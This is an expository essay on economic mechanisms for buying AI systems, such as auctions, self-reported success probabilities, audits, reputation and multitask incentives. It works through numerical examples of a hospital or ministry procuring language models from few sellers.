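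Real providers change, as He and colleagues found when they repeated their measurements after 13 and 43 days. The cheapest provider with acceptable accuracy and availability changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases over the first period and 2 of 18 over the second. Prices mostly stayed the same, and the usual causes were changes in availability, limits on use and providers leaving the market, though quality sometimes fell too.

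Quality also depends on the task. One provider's version of Llama was close to its rivals on knowledge questions but far worse at multi-step reasoning. A buyer therefore needs a separate record for each kind of work. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (2026) describes a similar design in which producers report their costs and the platform learns each one's value in each context. If the hospital needs five kinds of letter, it may have to grade five times as many letters.

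He and colleagues also built FACET, a system that doesn't give cheap providers the benefit of the doubt. It sends real requests to a trusted provider until a cheap one has passed tests on the same kind of task. This is the better approach for a hospital because the early mistakes occur in test letters instead of letters about patients. The hospital has to pay for the tests, and for the trusted provider in the meantime.

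### Asking providers to predict their own success

A buyer can also ask providers how likely they are to succeed and make them bear the cost of being wrong. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) designed an auction in which each provider reports, for each request, its cost and the chance that the buyer will accept its answer. The buyer scores each provider by multiplying that chance by the value of an acceptable answer and subtracting the cost. The provider with the highest positive score wins.

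The buyer then grades the answer as acceptable or not. The winner receives the value of an acceptable answer if its answer passes and nothing if it fails, minus the runner-up's score in either case.

Suppose an acceptable letter is worth 100 cents. Provider A has a 95% chance of success and a cost of 20 cents, so its score is 75. Provider B has an 85% chance and a cost of 15 cents, so its score is 70. A wins and receives 30 cents if the hospital accepts the letter, but owes the hospital 70 if it doesn't. A receives 25 cents on average, which leaves a profit of 5 after its costs. If B claimed a 95% chance, its score would rise to 80 and it would win. B would then receive 25 cents for an accepted letter and owe 75 for a rejected one, so it would lose 5 cents on average after its costs.

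With accurate grading, the hospital gains 70 cents whether A succeeds or fails, so A bears all the risk. But few companies would agree to owe 70 cents for a failed letter that cost 20 cents to produce. Chen and colleagues suggest that providers pay into a reserve in advance to cover such debts.

As with the scoring rule for fine-tuned models, a provider's payment depends on how its work turns out. But the auction gives the provider a reason to be honest only about its combined score. Provider A could report a 100% chance and a cost of 25, and its score would still be 75. The hospital therefore can't trust the reported chance as a measure of quality or use it to decide which provider is safest.

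Providers also predict what the grader will accept, which may differ from what is right. If the grader misses fluent mistakes, providers that make them can still score well. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is limited by the size of the errors in the grading and in the providers' predictions. They also assume that a provider learns nothing about its own chances from its rivals' scores. If those scores could shift its estimate by up to 5 percentage points, it could gain at most 5 cents per letter by misreporting.

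In tests on recorded answers from 11 older models, the auction gave better quality for the money than five existing routers on all six benchmarks. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.0003 to 0.03, on a scale where most scores were between 0.6 and 0.9. The providers were small prediction programs with no incentive to lie, so the tests provide little evidence about honesty. They also don't show whether real providers know enough about their own models to predict better than a router can.

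Providers submit only a price to the auction platform of Rontogiannis and colleagues, which needs thousands of grades to establish quality. The error-aware auction can choose well on the first request if providers predict well, and it needs a grade only for the winner's answer. It suits a buyer with varied requests if the providers can afford to lose money on some of them.

### Learning from a seller's response to a price

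A buyer can also learn from the prices a seller accepts. *Sequential Procurement with Contractual and Experimental Learning* (Gur, Macnamara and Saban, 2019) studies a buyer that repeatedly makes offers to one seller and can't commit to a long-term contract. The seller knows its cost and average quality, which stay the same. Actual quality varies between deliveries, and the contract can't tie payment to it.

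A high price attracts both kinds of seller, so the buyer can see what they deliver. The buyer can learn something about cost by offering a low price, because only some sellers will accept it. If both kinds are worth buying from, the buyer starts with high prices to learn about quality and may later offer low prices that partly separate the two kinds. If only one kind is worth buying from, the buyer relies on either the seller's responses or the delivered quality, but not both.

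The earlier sellers, with costs of 10 and 40, would both accept an offer of 40, and the buyer could then judge their systems in use. An offer of 10 would attract only the low-cost seller, and even that seller may refuse it because of the ratchet effect.

Gur and colleagues prove that being able to see the quality delivered doesn't always make a buyer better off. One plausible explanation is that a seller has reason to turn down a low price now if it expects the buyer to keep paying high prices in order to learn more. A buyer of AI systems may therefore do better to fix the length and price of a trial in advance.

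### Rewarding quality that no court can verify

A buyer's experience with a seller can also influence how well the seller performs, if the seller wants to win again. *Teaching an Old Dog a New Trick* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2017) shows how a buyer can use the reserve price to reward quality that it can see but can't prove in court, such as how easy a program is to use. The buyer holds an auction in every period and keeps the reserve price high as long as every winner delivers good quality. If one winner doesn't, the buyer permanently lowers the reserve price to the lowest cost any seller could have, so that no seller can make a profit.

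Suppose that each year, each of two sellers is equally likely to have a cost of 50 or 90. Good quality costs another 5. A seller makes a profit only when its cost is 50 and the other's is 90. This happens a quarter of the time and earns the seller 40, so its profit averages 10 a year. A seller that cheats saves 5 once but loses all future profits. It will therefore deliver good quality if it values a payment next year at a third or more of the same payment now.

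More competition weakens this incentive, because each seller has less future profit to lose. With four sellers the required fraction rises to two thirds, and with six to 89%. A company that expects to leave the market soon, or doubts that the hospital will buy again, may fall below the required fraction.

The hospital must also be willing to carry out its threat. With two sellers and a reserve price of 50, it would get no system in the one year out of four when both sellers have costs of 90. If even a system without the extra quality is worth more than 170 to the hospital, it will give in and pay more, and sellers who know this will cheat. A hospital that has come to depend on an AI system could easily be in this position. It would need to commit irreversibly to the lower reserve price in advance.

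Lowering the reserve price punishes honest sellers along with the one that cheated. The approach is meant for buyers that must treat all bidders equally and may not consider past performance, as under European Union rules. US federal agencies can consider it. Albano, Cesi and Iozzi (2025), in *To discriminate or not to discriminate*, compare the reserve price with a handicap, an amount the buyer adds to the bid of a seller that has failed before. In the example, a handicap of 45 would keep sellers honest if they were as patient as under the high reserve price, and the threat would work no matter how much the hospital needed the system. But a handicap on one seller lets the other charge more, so good quality would have to be worth at least 28.6 more to the hospital than it costs. With a reserve price, 12.5 would be enough if the basic system were worth 120.

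Both versions assume that the buyer judges quality without error. If the hospital mistook a good system for a poor one once in 20 purchases, permanent punishment would end the arrangement after 20 purchases on average, even if nobody cheated. *Should I Share or Should I Not?* (2025) shows that when public agencies share lists of excluded contractors, one agency's mistake can cost an honest contractor its business with all of them. Contractors that fear this may have less reason to deliver good quality.

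### Failures too rare to learn from

All of these methods depend on failures that happen often enough for the buyer to count. Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that a system makes a dangerous mistake in no more than one letter in a million. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of *n* letters without a dangerous mistake would be

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

This falls to 5% when *n* is about three million. At 100 letters a day, the hospital would need 82 years to reach that number. If one dangerous mistake occurred, the hospital would need about 4.7 million letters in total. The inference platform's margin of error would not help, because shrinking it to one in a million would take about 34 trillion graded answers.

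A thousand hospitals that each produced 100 letters a day could collect three million in a month. They would have to use the same version of the system and share their records, and their staff would have to notice every dangerous mistake. If staff noticed only half, the hospitals would need six million letters for the same evidence. The result would apply only to similar use in future, and would be little help in predicting how the system would handle a new kind of patient or deliberate attempts to make it fail.

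A model update restarts the count. If the seller updates its model every 90 days, a single hospital collects 9,000 letters from each version. Even if none of them contained a dangerous mistake, the hospital could rule out only a dangerous-mistake rate above about one in 3,000. The US government's clause requires advance notice of a new model, so the buyer knows when to start again. The hospital could keep part of the old record if it knew that the update had left the relevant behaviour unchanged, but it would have to test the new version or trust the seller on that.

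## What changes when there are only a few sellers?

A hospital unhappy with its provider can switch only if another seller has a suitable model. The number of such sellers depends on whether the hospital needs one of the best models, a sound copy of an openly available one, or a model adapted to its own work.

### How many AI sellers are there?

Few companies make the most capable models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six developers had a model that scored above 50 on the testing firm's index of general ability in mid-July, up from two in early June. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two developers had a model at the frontier. Two of the six, Moonshot AI and Z AI, are Chinese, so a buyer that ruled out Chinese models had four developers to choose from. In September, on a revised version of the index, Artificial Analysis gave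 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI 53 points each, and Meta's came next with 48.

A buyer who will accept a cheaper, less capable model has more sellers to choose from. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Eight of them offered the best performance available at some price, up from two about three years earlier. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it.

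*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures seller concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly the change from two equal sellers to five. The paper classes the later figure as moderate concentration, but the 2023 US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as high.

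Many more companies sell access to models that others developed. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted the sellers on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software access to hundreds of models. By December 2025, 90 companies had run models for customers there, up from 27 in November 2024. Most of the newcomers ran open models.

But a buyer that has settled on one model often has little choice of seller. In the month to early December, 137 open models had a single provider, 32 had two, and only 14 had ten or more. Most closed models also had a single provider. Those with two were usually OpenAI models sold by both OpenAI and Microsoft, so a buyer could compare prices and service but would get the same model from either.

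Fine-tuned models are the most numerous. Demirer and colleagues note that thousands of developers have published hundreds of thousands of open models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. But very few of these models would suit discharge letters, and developers who publish a model are not necessarily offering to support it in a hospital.

### Auctions with fewer bidders

Losing a bidder can hurt the buyer or help it, depending on how quickly quality rises with cost. Suppose sellers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the buyer holds a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1. The costs of *n* sellers divide the range into *n* + 1 gaps that are equal on average, so the lowest cost averages 1/(*n* + 1) and the second-lowest, which sets the price, averages 2/(*n* + 1). The price formula also holds for a single bidder, who receives the reserve price of 1.

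If a system that costs *q* is worth *v*(*q*) = 3*q*, the buyer's average gain from the auction is

3/(*n* + 1) − 2/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1).

The buyer could instead offer one seller a price of 1, which any seller would accept. The buyer would get a system of average cost and gain 3/2 − 1 = 1/2.

If every system is worth 2, the winner's cost no longer affects what the buyer gets, and the auction's average gain is

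2 − 2/(*n* + 1).

| Bidders | Auction, *v* = 3*q* | One offer of 1, *v* = 3*q* | Auction, *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1.82 |

When *v* = 3*q*, each extra bidder makes the auction worse, because the winner is likely to be cheaper and of lower quality. When every system is instead worth 2, losing a bidder costs the buyer 2/[*n*(*n* + 1)], where *n* is the number of bidders before the loss. Going from two bidders to one costs the buyer 1/3, while going from ten to nine costs less than 0.02.

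Both results come from one formula. If *v*(*q*) = *a* + *bq*, the auction's average gain is *a* + (*b* − 2)/(*n* + 1), so extra bidders help if *b* is below 2 and hurt if it is above. The same two-for-one threshold determines whether price competition is worth keeping, so having few sellers mainly hurts buyers who were right to hold an auction.

The designs between an auction and a fixed offer depend less on the number of sellers. With the floor price of 75 from the earlier example, the buyer would gain 33.3 on average with one seller, 36.8 with two, and 37.4 with three.

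Two bidders can also collude more easily than ten. If all the bidders agree that only the cheapest will bid, that seller receives the reserve price. The buyer then gains 1 when every system is worth 2, however many sellers there are. Collusion can't raise the price in a fixed offer, because that price does not depend on anyone's bid.

### When only one seller qualifies

A quality threshold can leave only one bidder in a market with several sellers. The inference platform designed by Rontogiannis and colleagues lists the providers that might meet the threshold and pays the winner a price set by the next provider on the list. If nobody else is on the list, it pays its maximum price. In the earlier example, provider A bid 2 cents a letter, provider B bid 3, and A received 3. If B dropped off the list, A would receive the maximum of 10 cents without changing its bid or its service.

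The analysis assumes that at least two providers qualify. In the test on science questions exactly two did, so if either had left, there would have been no competition. Learning more about quality can also raise the price. While the platform has few grades for a poor provider, it keeps that provider on the list, and the provider's bid can hold down what the winner is paid. Once the platform has enough grades to exclude the provider, that bid no longer limits the payment.

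The same problem is worse in the error-aware auction, in which providers predict their own success. The hospital's gain equals the runner-up's score, which was 70 cents in the earlier example. With only one provider, the hospital would gain nothing, because that provider would collect the full value of every acceptable letter.

A hospital can limit the damage by setting the maximum price at the most it would actually pay a lone seller. Before adopting a stricter quality threshold, it should also work out how many bidders would remain. Raising the requirement from 95% to 97% of letters without serious mistakes might leave only one provider, and the hospital would then pay more both for the higher quality and because the provider had no competition.

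Having few sellers can weaken random audits, even though the number of sellers does not appear in the audit formula, because part of what a dishonest seller stands to lose is future business. Take the seller that would gain $20,000 from a false claim and lose $80,000 if caught, and suppose $60,000 of that loss is future sales to the hospital. If the hospital has no other supplier and must keep buying, the seller loses only $20,000, and the required chance of catching it rises from 20% to 50%.

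### Can the buyer threaten to buy from nobody?

Some mechanisms depend on the buyer's threat to walk away. Under the simple threshold rule that Gersbach and colleagues use as a benchmark, the buyer refuses to buy at the high price if more sellers claim high quality than the number it knows to be good. Suppose two of four sellers have good systems, and the buyer wants one good system for 100.5. If three sellers claim high quality, the buyer must refuse them all under the rule. But two of the three are telling the truth, so a random pick would be good two times in three. If a good system is worth more than 151 to the buyer and a poor one is worth nothing, the buyer would rather pick one at random than buy nothing. A seller with a poor system who foresees this expects 33.5 from lying and 0.5 from honesty.

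A ministry that needs a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, is likely to have only a few sellers to choose from. Some evidence suggests that such buyers do not see cheaper models as good substitutes. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet accounted for less than 30% of use on the OpenRouter marketplace. Closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weeks, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open models. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, describes business demand for trusted frontier models as apparently insensitive to price, but this is a remark about an example model, not an estimate.

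Buyers may be paying for something that benchmarks don't measure, or they may find switching too much trouble. In either case, a buyer's threat to leave is weaker than one would expect from the number of sellers.

A buyer's threat to wait is easier to believe, because a better or less expensive model may soon appear. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually keeps its place for only a few months. In July 2026, OpenAI released a model that came within one point of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, at $1.04 per task compared with the leader's $2.75. A ministry that can manage with its current system for a few more months has more bargaining power than one whose contract ends next week.

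The US government's attempt to write testing rights into its contracts shows how much a very large buyer can insist on. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the General Services Administration (GSA) received more than 75 comments on its June draft. The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the proposal, and companies warned that they might have to seek government work outside GSA. That threat is limited because they would still be selling to the government. The final clause that GSA issued in September still lets the government test systems and suspend their use.

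The comments also suggest that much of the bargaining power lies with the developers who supply these contractors. An industry group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, said that contractors who use other companies' models generally can't guarantee neutrality, stop the developer's staff from reviewing content, or force the developer to disclose a model's intermediate steps. Contractors were asking for lighter duties, so they had a reason to understate their control. But if the group's claim is even partly true of companies that sell to the federal government, a single hospital's reseller is unlikely to get better terms.

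### Comparing groups of two

The Devil's Menu, which sets prices by comparing the claims of different groups, was designed for many sellers. It is useless with one seller in each group, because a buyer who knows how many good systems each group contains already knows whether each seller's system is good.

The smallest case worth considering has two groups, each with one good and one poor seller. Let good sellers have a reservation price of *V* = 100, let ε = 0.5, and let the buyer select one group. The formula for the lowest safe payment to a poor seller in the selected group still works, and gives 100/2 + 1 = 51. The costs are then:

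- 100.5 + 51 + 1 = 152.5 with four prices, where the last 1 goes to the poor seller in the other group;
- 100.5 + 1 + 1 = 102.5 with six prices;
- 100.5 + 100.5 = 201 if the buyer simply takes everything in one group at the high price.

The six-price figure relies on the extra rule, described earlier, for a buyer that selects only one group.

The saving depends on the buyer knowing that exactly one seller in each pair is good. If each system independently has an even chance of being good, both pairs meet this condition only a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that one pair has two good sellers and the other has two poor ones. One of the poor sellers can say "high", and its pair still wins, with one "high" claim against the other pair's two. The buyer pays 151.5 for the winning pair and gets two poor systems.

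Collusion also becomes easier and more damaging. Under the four-price rules, the two poor sellers expect 26 each if everyone is honest and 50.5 each if they both lie. Either could break the agreement and collect 51, only 0.5 more. If they meet in a similar tender every year, and breaking the agreement would end it for good, they will keep to it as long as they value next year's money at least 2% as much as this year's. With six prices the threshold is about 50%, which most companies would still exceed.

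An agreement within one pair is worse for the buyer. A good seller expects a profit of only 0.25, so its poor neighbour can pay it 1 to say "low". The pair then makes no "high" claims and is certain to be selected. The poor seller receives 51, the good seller refuses the same price, and the buyer gets no good system. In the earlier example with ten sellers in each group, the buyer lost one good system out of four to a bribe of this kind.

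### Using a rival's claim as evidence

A buyer with two sellers may be able to use a different kind of comparison, which needs no groups. Crémer and McLean (1988) showed that when bidders' private information is correlated, an auction organiser can eliminate information rents by making each bidder's payment depend on what the others report.

Suppose two companies have adapted the same underlying model for discharge letters, and a purchasing agency will buy both systems. Each system is either poor, which costs its seller 10, or good, which costs its seller 40. Poor and good systems are equally common, and 80% of the time both systems are of the same kind. The agency pays 10 for a system that its seller reports as poor. It pays 50 for a system reported as good if the rival also reports "good", and nothing if the rival reports "poor".

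If the rival is honest, a seller with a good system who tells the truth receives 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average, which just covers its cost. A seller with a poor system who claims it is good receives 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average, the same as for admitting the truth. The agency therefore pays each seller only its cost on average. Without the comparison, it would have to pay 40 for every system, leaving a seller with a poor one a rent of 30.

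This result is remarkable for a buyer with only two sellers, but economists have long doubted that anyone could use it. The example shows the usual objections.

Sellers have to accept large losses for reasons outside their control. An honest owner of a good system works for nothing one time in five. The weaker the correlation, the larger the stakes must be. If the systems matched only 60% of the time, the agency would have to pay the seller 100 when the rival agreed and charge the seller 50 when it did not. At 51%, the payment would be 775 and the charge 725. Small companies could not pay such a charge, and companies that avoid risk would not bid.

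The buyer must also know how strong the correlation is. If the agency believes it is 80% but the true figure is 70%, an honest owner of a good system expects 35 and stays away. Gersbach and colleagues point out that their menu does not require this knowledge, because the buyer needs to know the relative numbers of good sellers in each group, not how sellers' beliefs are correlated. The menu also lets sellers walk away after they see the price, whereas the agency in this example has to make them accept a payment of zero.

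Honesty isn't the only stable outcome either. If each seller expects the other to say "good" whatever the truth, both will say it and receive 50 every time, without needing a secret agreement.

### Sellers who expect to renegotiate

Even if ten sellers bid for a contract, the buyer has only one seller after awarding it, and the two may later renegotiate the price. Fugger, Gretschko and Pollrich (2019), in *Sequential Procurement with Limited Commitment*, surveyed procurement consultants, whose median estimate of the chance of renegotiating an initial price was 50%. The initial price typically lasted 24 months, about a fifth of the life of a car-industry project.

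Sellers who expect this face the ratchet effect during the auction itself. In a first-price auction, the buyer pays the winner's own bid, so a low bid reveals low costs. If the later business is large enough, all sellers may submit the same high bid. The buyer then pays too much and chooses a supplier at random. In a second-price auction, the winner can bid low without revealing how low its costs are, as long as the buyer sees the price but not the winner's bid.

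The incentive is easy to calculate in Fugger and colleagues' experiment. Two suppliers each had a cost of 0 or 11, with equal probability, and could bid 0, 6 or 11. A computerised buyer then gave the winner a second contract of the same size, at the lowest price that the winner was certain to accept given its bid. In the first-price version, a low-cost supplier that won with a bid of 6 would earn 6 on the first contract and nothing on the second, because its bid would reveal that its cost was 0. If it bid 11 and won, it would earn 22 across the two contracts. Against a rival that also bid 11, it would win half the time and earn 11 on average, compared with 6 from the lower bid.

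More competition can break this pattern. If every supplier bids 11, each expects 22/*n*. With three suppliers that is 7.3, which is more than the 6 a supplier would get by undercutting the others. With four it is 5.5, so a supplier would do better by bidding 6. If the follow-up contract were four times as large, even nine suppliers could keep bidding high.

The researchers had 144 people play the suppliers over 30 rounds. One group bid in a first-price auction without renegotiation, in which the price of the first contract also applied to the follow-up contract. The table compares what the buyer paid for both contracts with what it would have paid if low-cost suppliers had bid in their own best interest.

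| Auction | Best-interest bidding | Average | By the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, renegotiated | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Second-price, renegotiated | 16.5 | 18.1 | 17.7 |
| First-price, price fixed | 14.5 | 15.7 | 15.2 |

Low-cost suppliers submitted the high bid far more often in the renegotiated first-price auction than in the others. Over all the rounds, the two renegotiated auctions cost the buyer about the same, because participants took time to learn to hide their costs. By the end, the second-price one was clearly cheaper. Experienced AI companies would presumably learn to hide their costs in fewer than 30 rounds.

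A public buyer may struggle to get this benefit, because transparency rules can require it to open or publish every bid. The buyer would need an outside party to run the auction and report only the winner and the price. The experiment concerned costs, not quality. But a seller that expects a tougher deal after revealing low costs has a similar reason to hide anything else that would weaken its position at renewal.

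Some buyers must have the follow-up contract filled. Fugger and colleagues give the example of a carmaker, which will not cancel a new model just because it failed to get the best price on a steering wheel. If the winner's future costs could also fall anywhere in the same range whatever its initial costs were, such a buyer will offer a price equal to the highest possible cost, regardless of what it has learned. Sellers then have nothing to gain by hiding information, but the buyer pays a high price.

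When a dependent hospital negotiates follow-up work, the seller may sometimes be the one to name the price. The researchers also considered this case and found that it makes sellers less secretive and leads them to bid lower at the start. Suppose a letter costs 20 cents to produce and is worth 60 to the hospital, the follow-up business is four times the size of the first contract, and the seller will name its price half the time. The seller can then expect at least 4 × 0.5 × 40 = 80 cents of later profit for each letter in the first contract, so it could supply those letters free and still come out ahead. A seller may therefore bid very low because it expects the hospital to find it hard to leave.

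The hospital can reduce this risk by asking for bids on the whole period, with a right to renew at the price it accepts. But fixing the price for years would be expensive in a market where quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, by the OECD's measure. The contract should therefore let the hospital renew at the original price or the seller's current list price, whichever is lower.

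## What happens when safety has several dimensions?

Most of the examples so far describe a system's quality with one number, but safety usually needs several. A model can refuse almost every attempt to misuse it and still invent facts, while another may rarely make mistakes but be easy to trick into helping a criminal.

### Two systems with the same reservation price

Suppose a ministry wants an assistant that the public can use. Half the sellers have a system of kind A, which resists misuse but is unreliable. The other half have kind B, which is reliable but easy to misuse. The ministry worries more about misuse than unreliability, so it values A at 100 and B at 40. Every seller has a reservation price of 60.

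Prices and chances of winning can separate sellers only by reservation price, and here sellers with A and sellers with B have the same one, 60. If an offer brings an expected payment of *T* and a chance *P* of a sale, either kind of seller has an expected gain of *T* − 60*P*, so whatever report is best for one is also best for the other.

The ministry can at best make sellers indifferent between lying and telling the truth. It could offer 60 for any system reported as A and refuse any system reported as B. Sellers then make no profit whether they report A or B, so they have no reason to lie. If they all tell the truth, the ministry gains 40 from half the sellers it asks, an average of 20 per seller. But suppose winning also brings a seller something worth 1, such as a well-known customer to mention to others. Sellers of B will then report A, and the ministry's average gain falls to 70 − 60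 = 10. Cutting the price to 59 would make sellers indifferent again only if the extra benefit were worth exactly 1 to all of them. Sellers of B who valued it more would still lie, and sellers who valued it less would leave, including some with A.

More elaborate rules have the same limit. Let *U*(*c*) be the highest expected profit that a seller with reservation price *c* can make under the ministry's rules. If that seller's best option gives it a chance *P* of a sale, *U* falls at rate *P* as *c* rises, because a small increase in *c* lowers expected profit by *P* times that increase. Since *U* depends only on *c*, sellers of A and B with the same reservation price have the same chance of a sale. The only exceptions are values of *c* where the rate jumps and a seller is indifferent between two options, and hardly any seller will be at such a value if reservation prices vary smoothly.

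### The general results

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved a much broader result in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*. They call a mechanism efficient if it always chooses the option with the greatest total benefit to everyone. In their model, each party's private information varies continuously and is independent of what the others know, and payments can depend on everyone's reports. In this setting, an efficient mechanism can't be incentive compatible if one party knows something that affects another's benefit but not its own. One example is a seller's knowledge of how easily people can misuse its system. Subsidies wouldn't help, because the result holds even if an outsider covers any shortfall in the payments.

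The problem can remain even when each piece of information affects the party that holds it. Suppose a developer can supply a hospital with a cautious version or a fast version of its system. The developer gains *x* from supplying the cautious version and *y* from supplying the fast one, and only the developer knows *x* and *y*. The hospital gains 2*x* from the cautious version and *y* from the fast one, so the total benefit is 3*x* or 2*y*. The hospital can influence the choice by paying more for one version.

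- If *x* is 20, the two versions are equally good when *y* is 30. To make the developer switch at exactly that point, the hospital must pay 10 more for the cautious version.
- If *x* is 40, they are equally good when *y* is 60, and the extra payment must be 20.

The hospital doesn't know *x*, and asking would not help, because the developer would give whichever answer paid more. If the hospital pays 10 extra, a developer with *x* = 40 and *y* = 55 will supply the fast version, since 55 is more than 40 + 10. The total benefit is then 110, when it could have been 120.

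An efficient rule would be possible if the developer's trade-off between *x* and *y* matched the trade-off for total benefit, which Jehiel and Moldovanu call the congruence condition. Here the developer weighs *x* and *y* equally, but their weights in total benefit are three to two. If the hospital gained 2*y* from the fast version, the weights would match and no extra payment would be needed, but the slightest change in them would break the match. The condition is much easier to meet when a party has only one piece of private information. The options in which that information matters more to the party must also be those in which it matters more to total benefit, but the proportions need not match.

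These results rule out perfect efficiency, but a mechanism could still come close. Jehiel and Moldovanu give an example in which efficiency fails even when one bidder's information hardly affects the other, and the loss there could be very small. Their proof also requires the bidders' information to be independent. *Efficient Auction Mechanisms with Interdependent Valuations and Multidimensional Signals* describes a modified second-price auction that makes extra payments to bidders and can be efficient when their information is related. Those payments can be tiny if each bidder knows little that the others' information doesn't reveal. Most importantly for a buyer of AI, payments in Jehiel and Moldovanu's model depend only on reports, so the proof doesn't cover a buyer that tests the systems.

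A later theorem uses a stricter standard, ex post implementation, under which telling the truth must be best for each party whatever the others know. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) considers rules without lotteries, for parties who have several pieces of private information that affect one another's benefits. Except for special combinations of preferences, the only rules that meet the standard choose the same option whatever anyone reports. According to the paper, any other rule would require all the parties to trade off pieces of information against each other at certain matching rates, which they almost never do.

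Much of procurement falls outside the theorem. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, points out that the theorem assumes that, for any two outcomes, at least two parties care which one occurs. This assumption fails if sellers care only about their own sales, because seller 1 is then the only seller who cares whether the ministry buys from seller 1 or from nobody. Bikhchandani constructs an auction of a single item that meets the strict standard, although the item goes unsold when the two highest bidders value it almost equally. The take-it-or-leave-it offers described earlier also meet this standard, because each seller needs to know only its own reservation price.

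The theorem better fits a group of hospitals choosing one system to share, since every hospital cares which system they choose. Even there, a weaker standard may be achievable. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) gives an example of a rule under which each party's behaviour is best given what the mechanism reveals about the others.

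### When a contract rewards benchmark scores

When a buyer can test only some properties, paying for good results on those can reduce the seller's effort on the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks and receives a fixed sum plus a bonus for each measured result. If the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. If an important task can't be measured, and the worker will do a reasonable amount of work for fixed pay, the best bonus for the measured task may be zero, even if the measurement is excellent.

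Their main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her rating. When a contract rewards benchmark scores, AI developers are likewise tempted to neglect whatever the benchmark leaves out or to train the model on the benchmark's questions.

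Suppose a developer assigns ten engineers to a hospital's system. If *m* of them work on benchmark accuracy, they add 30√*m* to its value, and if *u* of them look for rare harms, they add 30√*u*. Under a fixed fee, the developer has no reason to favour either task, so it splits the team evenly, as the hospital asks, which adds 134. If the hospital offers a bonus for the benchmark score and the developer moves all ten engineers to accuracy, the total added falls to 95, even though accuracy work adds 41% more than before. To make up the loss, the bonus would have to lead the developer to assign another ten engineers to accuracy.

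A fixed price has a similar effect, because the seller keeps every dollar it saves on work that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showing that some buyers agree to cover a seller's costs instead, partly because they care about quality. Covering costs removes the reward for skimping on safety, but also the reward for avoiding waste.

Another remedy is to separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A hospital could pay the developer according to the model's accuracy and pay a second company a fixed fee to look for dangerous failures. The separation would be incomplete, since only the developer can retrain the model, and changes that improve accuracy may cause new failures. The hospital would also need the right to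 make the developer fix failures.

If testing every property costs too much, the hospital can choose at random which to test. Take the seller from the audit example, which stays honest if a false claim has a 20% chance of detection. Suppose it makes claims about five properties, and the hospital can afford to test only one. If the hospital announces the property in advance, the seller can safely lie about the other four. If the hospital picks the property at random after the seller has made its claims, a single false claim has the required 20% chance of detection, provided that the test never misses. But the hospital can't include a property that it has no way of testing.

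### Thirty-two types and 64 prices

The Devil's Menu relies on what the buyer knows about groups of sellers rather than on tests, but it becomes unwieldy when quality has several dimensions. Gersbach and colleagues say the menu can be extended from two types of seller to any number *T*, with 2*T* prices. Five yes-or-no safety properties give 2⁵ = 32 types, so the menu would need 64 prices, and with ten properties it would need 2,048.

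The buyer must also know how many sellers of each type are in each group, or at least how these numbers differ between groups. With 32 types and five groups, that means 160 counts. A group of ten sellers would lack at least 22 of the types. To average four sellers of each type per group, the buyer would need 640 sellers.

Even 64 prices wouldn't separate A from B. Suppose a group contains one seller of each. If the seller of A reports B and the seller of B reports A, the counts still match what the buyer expected. The two sellers have the same reservation price and face the same prices, so if honesty is an equilibrium, the swap is one too. The original menu relied on good and poor sellers having different reservation prices, which sellers of A and B don't have.

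The buyer could simplify the menu by asking only whether a system has all five properties. There would then be two types and four prices again. But if each system has an 80% chance of having each property, independently of the others, only about a third of systems will have all five. The buyer would treat a system with one minor weakness the same as one that fails on everything.

### Scoring auctions when quality is in the contract

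A buyer can do much better if the contract can specify every property it cares about. Asker and Cantillon (2010) studied this case in *Procurement when price and quality matter*, using the example of a highway authority that cares about both the price of repairs and how long they take. Each supplier privately knows its fixed cost and its cost for each extra unit of quality. Each cost can be high or low, so there are four types of supplier.

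In their scoring auctions, an offer's score is the value the buyer places on its quality *q*, minus the price. In most of the simulations, that value is 3√*q*. A supplier with a fixed cost of 1.5 and a cost of 1 per unit of quality does best to offer a quality of 2.25, and can score up to 4.5 − 2.25 − 1.5 = 0.75 without making a loss. A supplier with a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit does best to offer 0.56, and can score up to 0.125. The first supplier therefore wins, despite its higher fixed cost.

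The auction works because it reduces everything a supplier knows about its costs to one number, the highest score it can afford to offer. This would still hold if *q* were a list of five safety properties, provided the contract could enforce all five.

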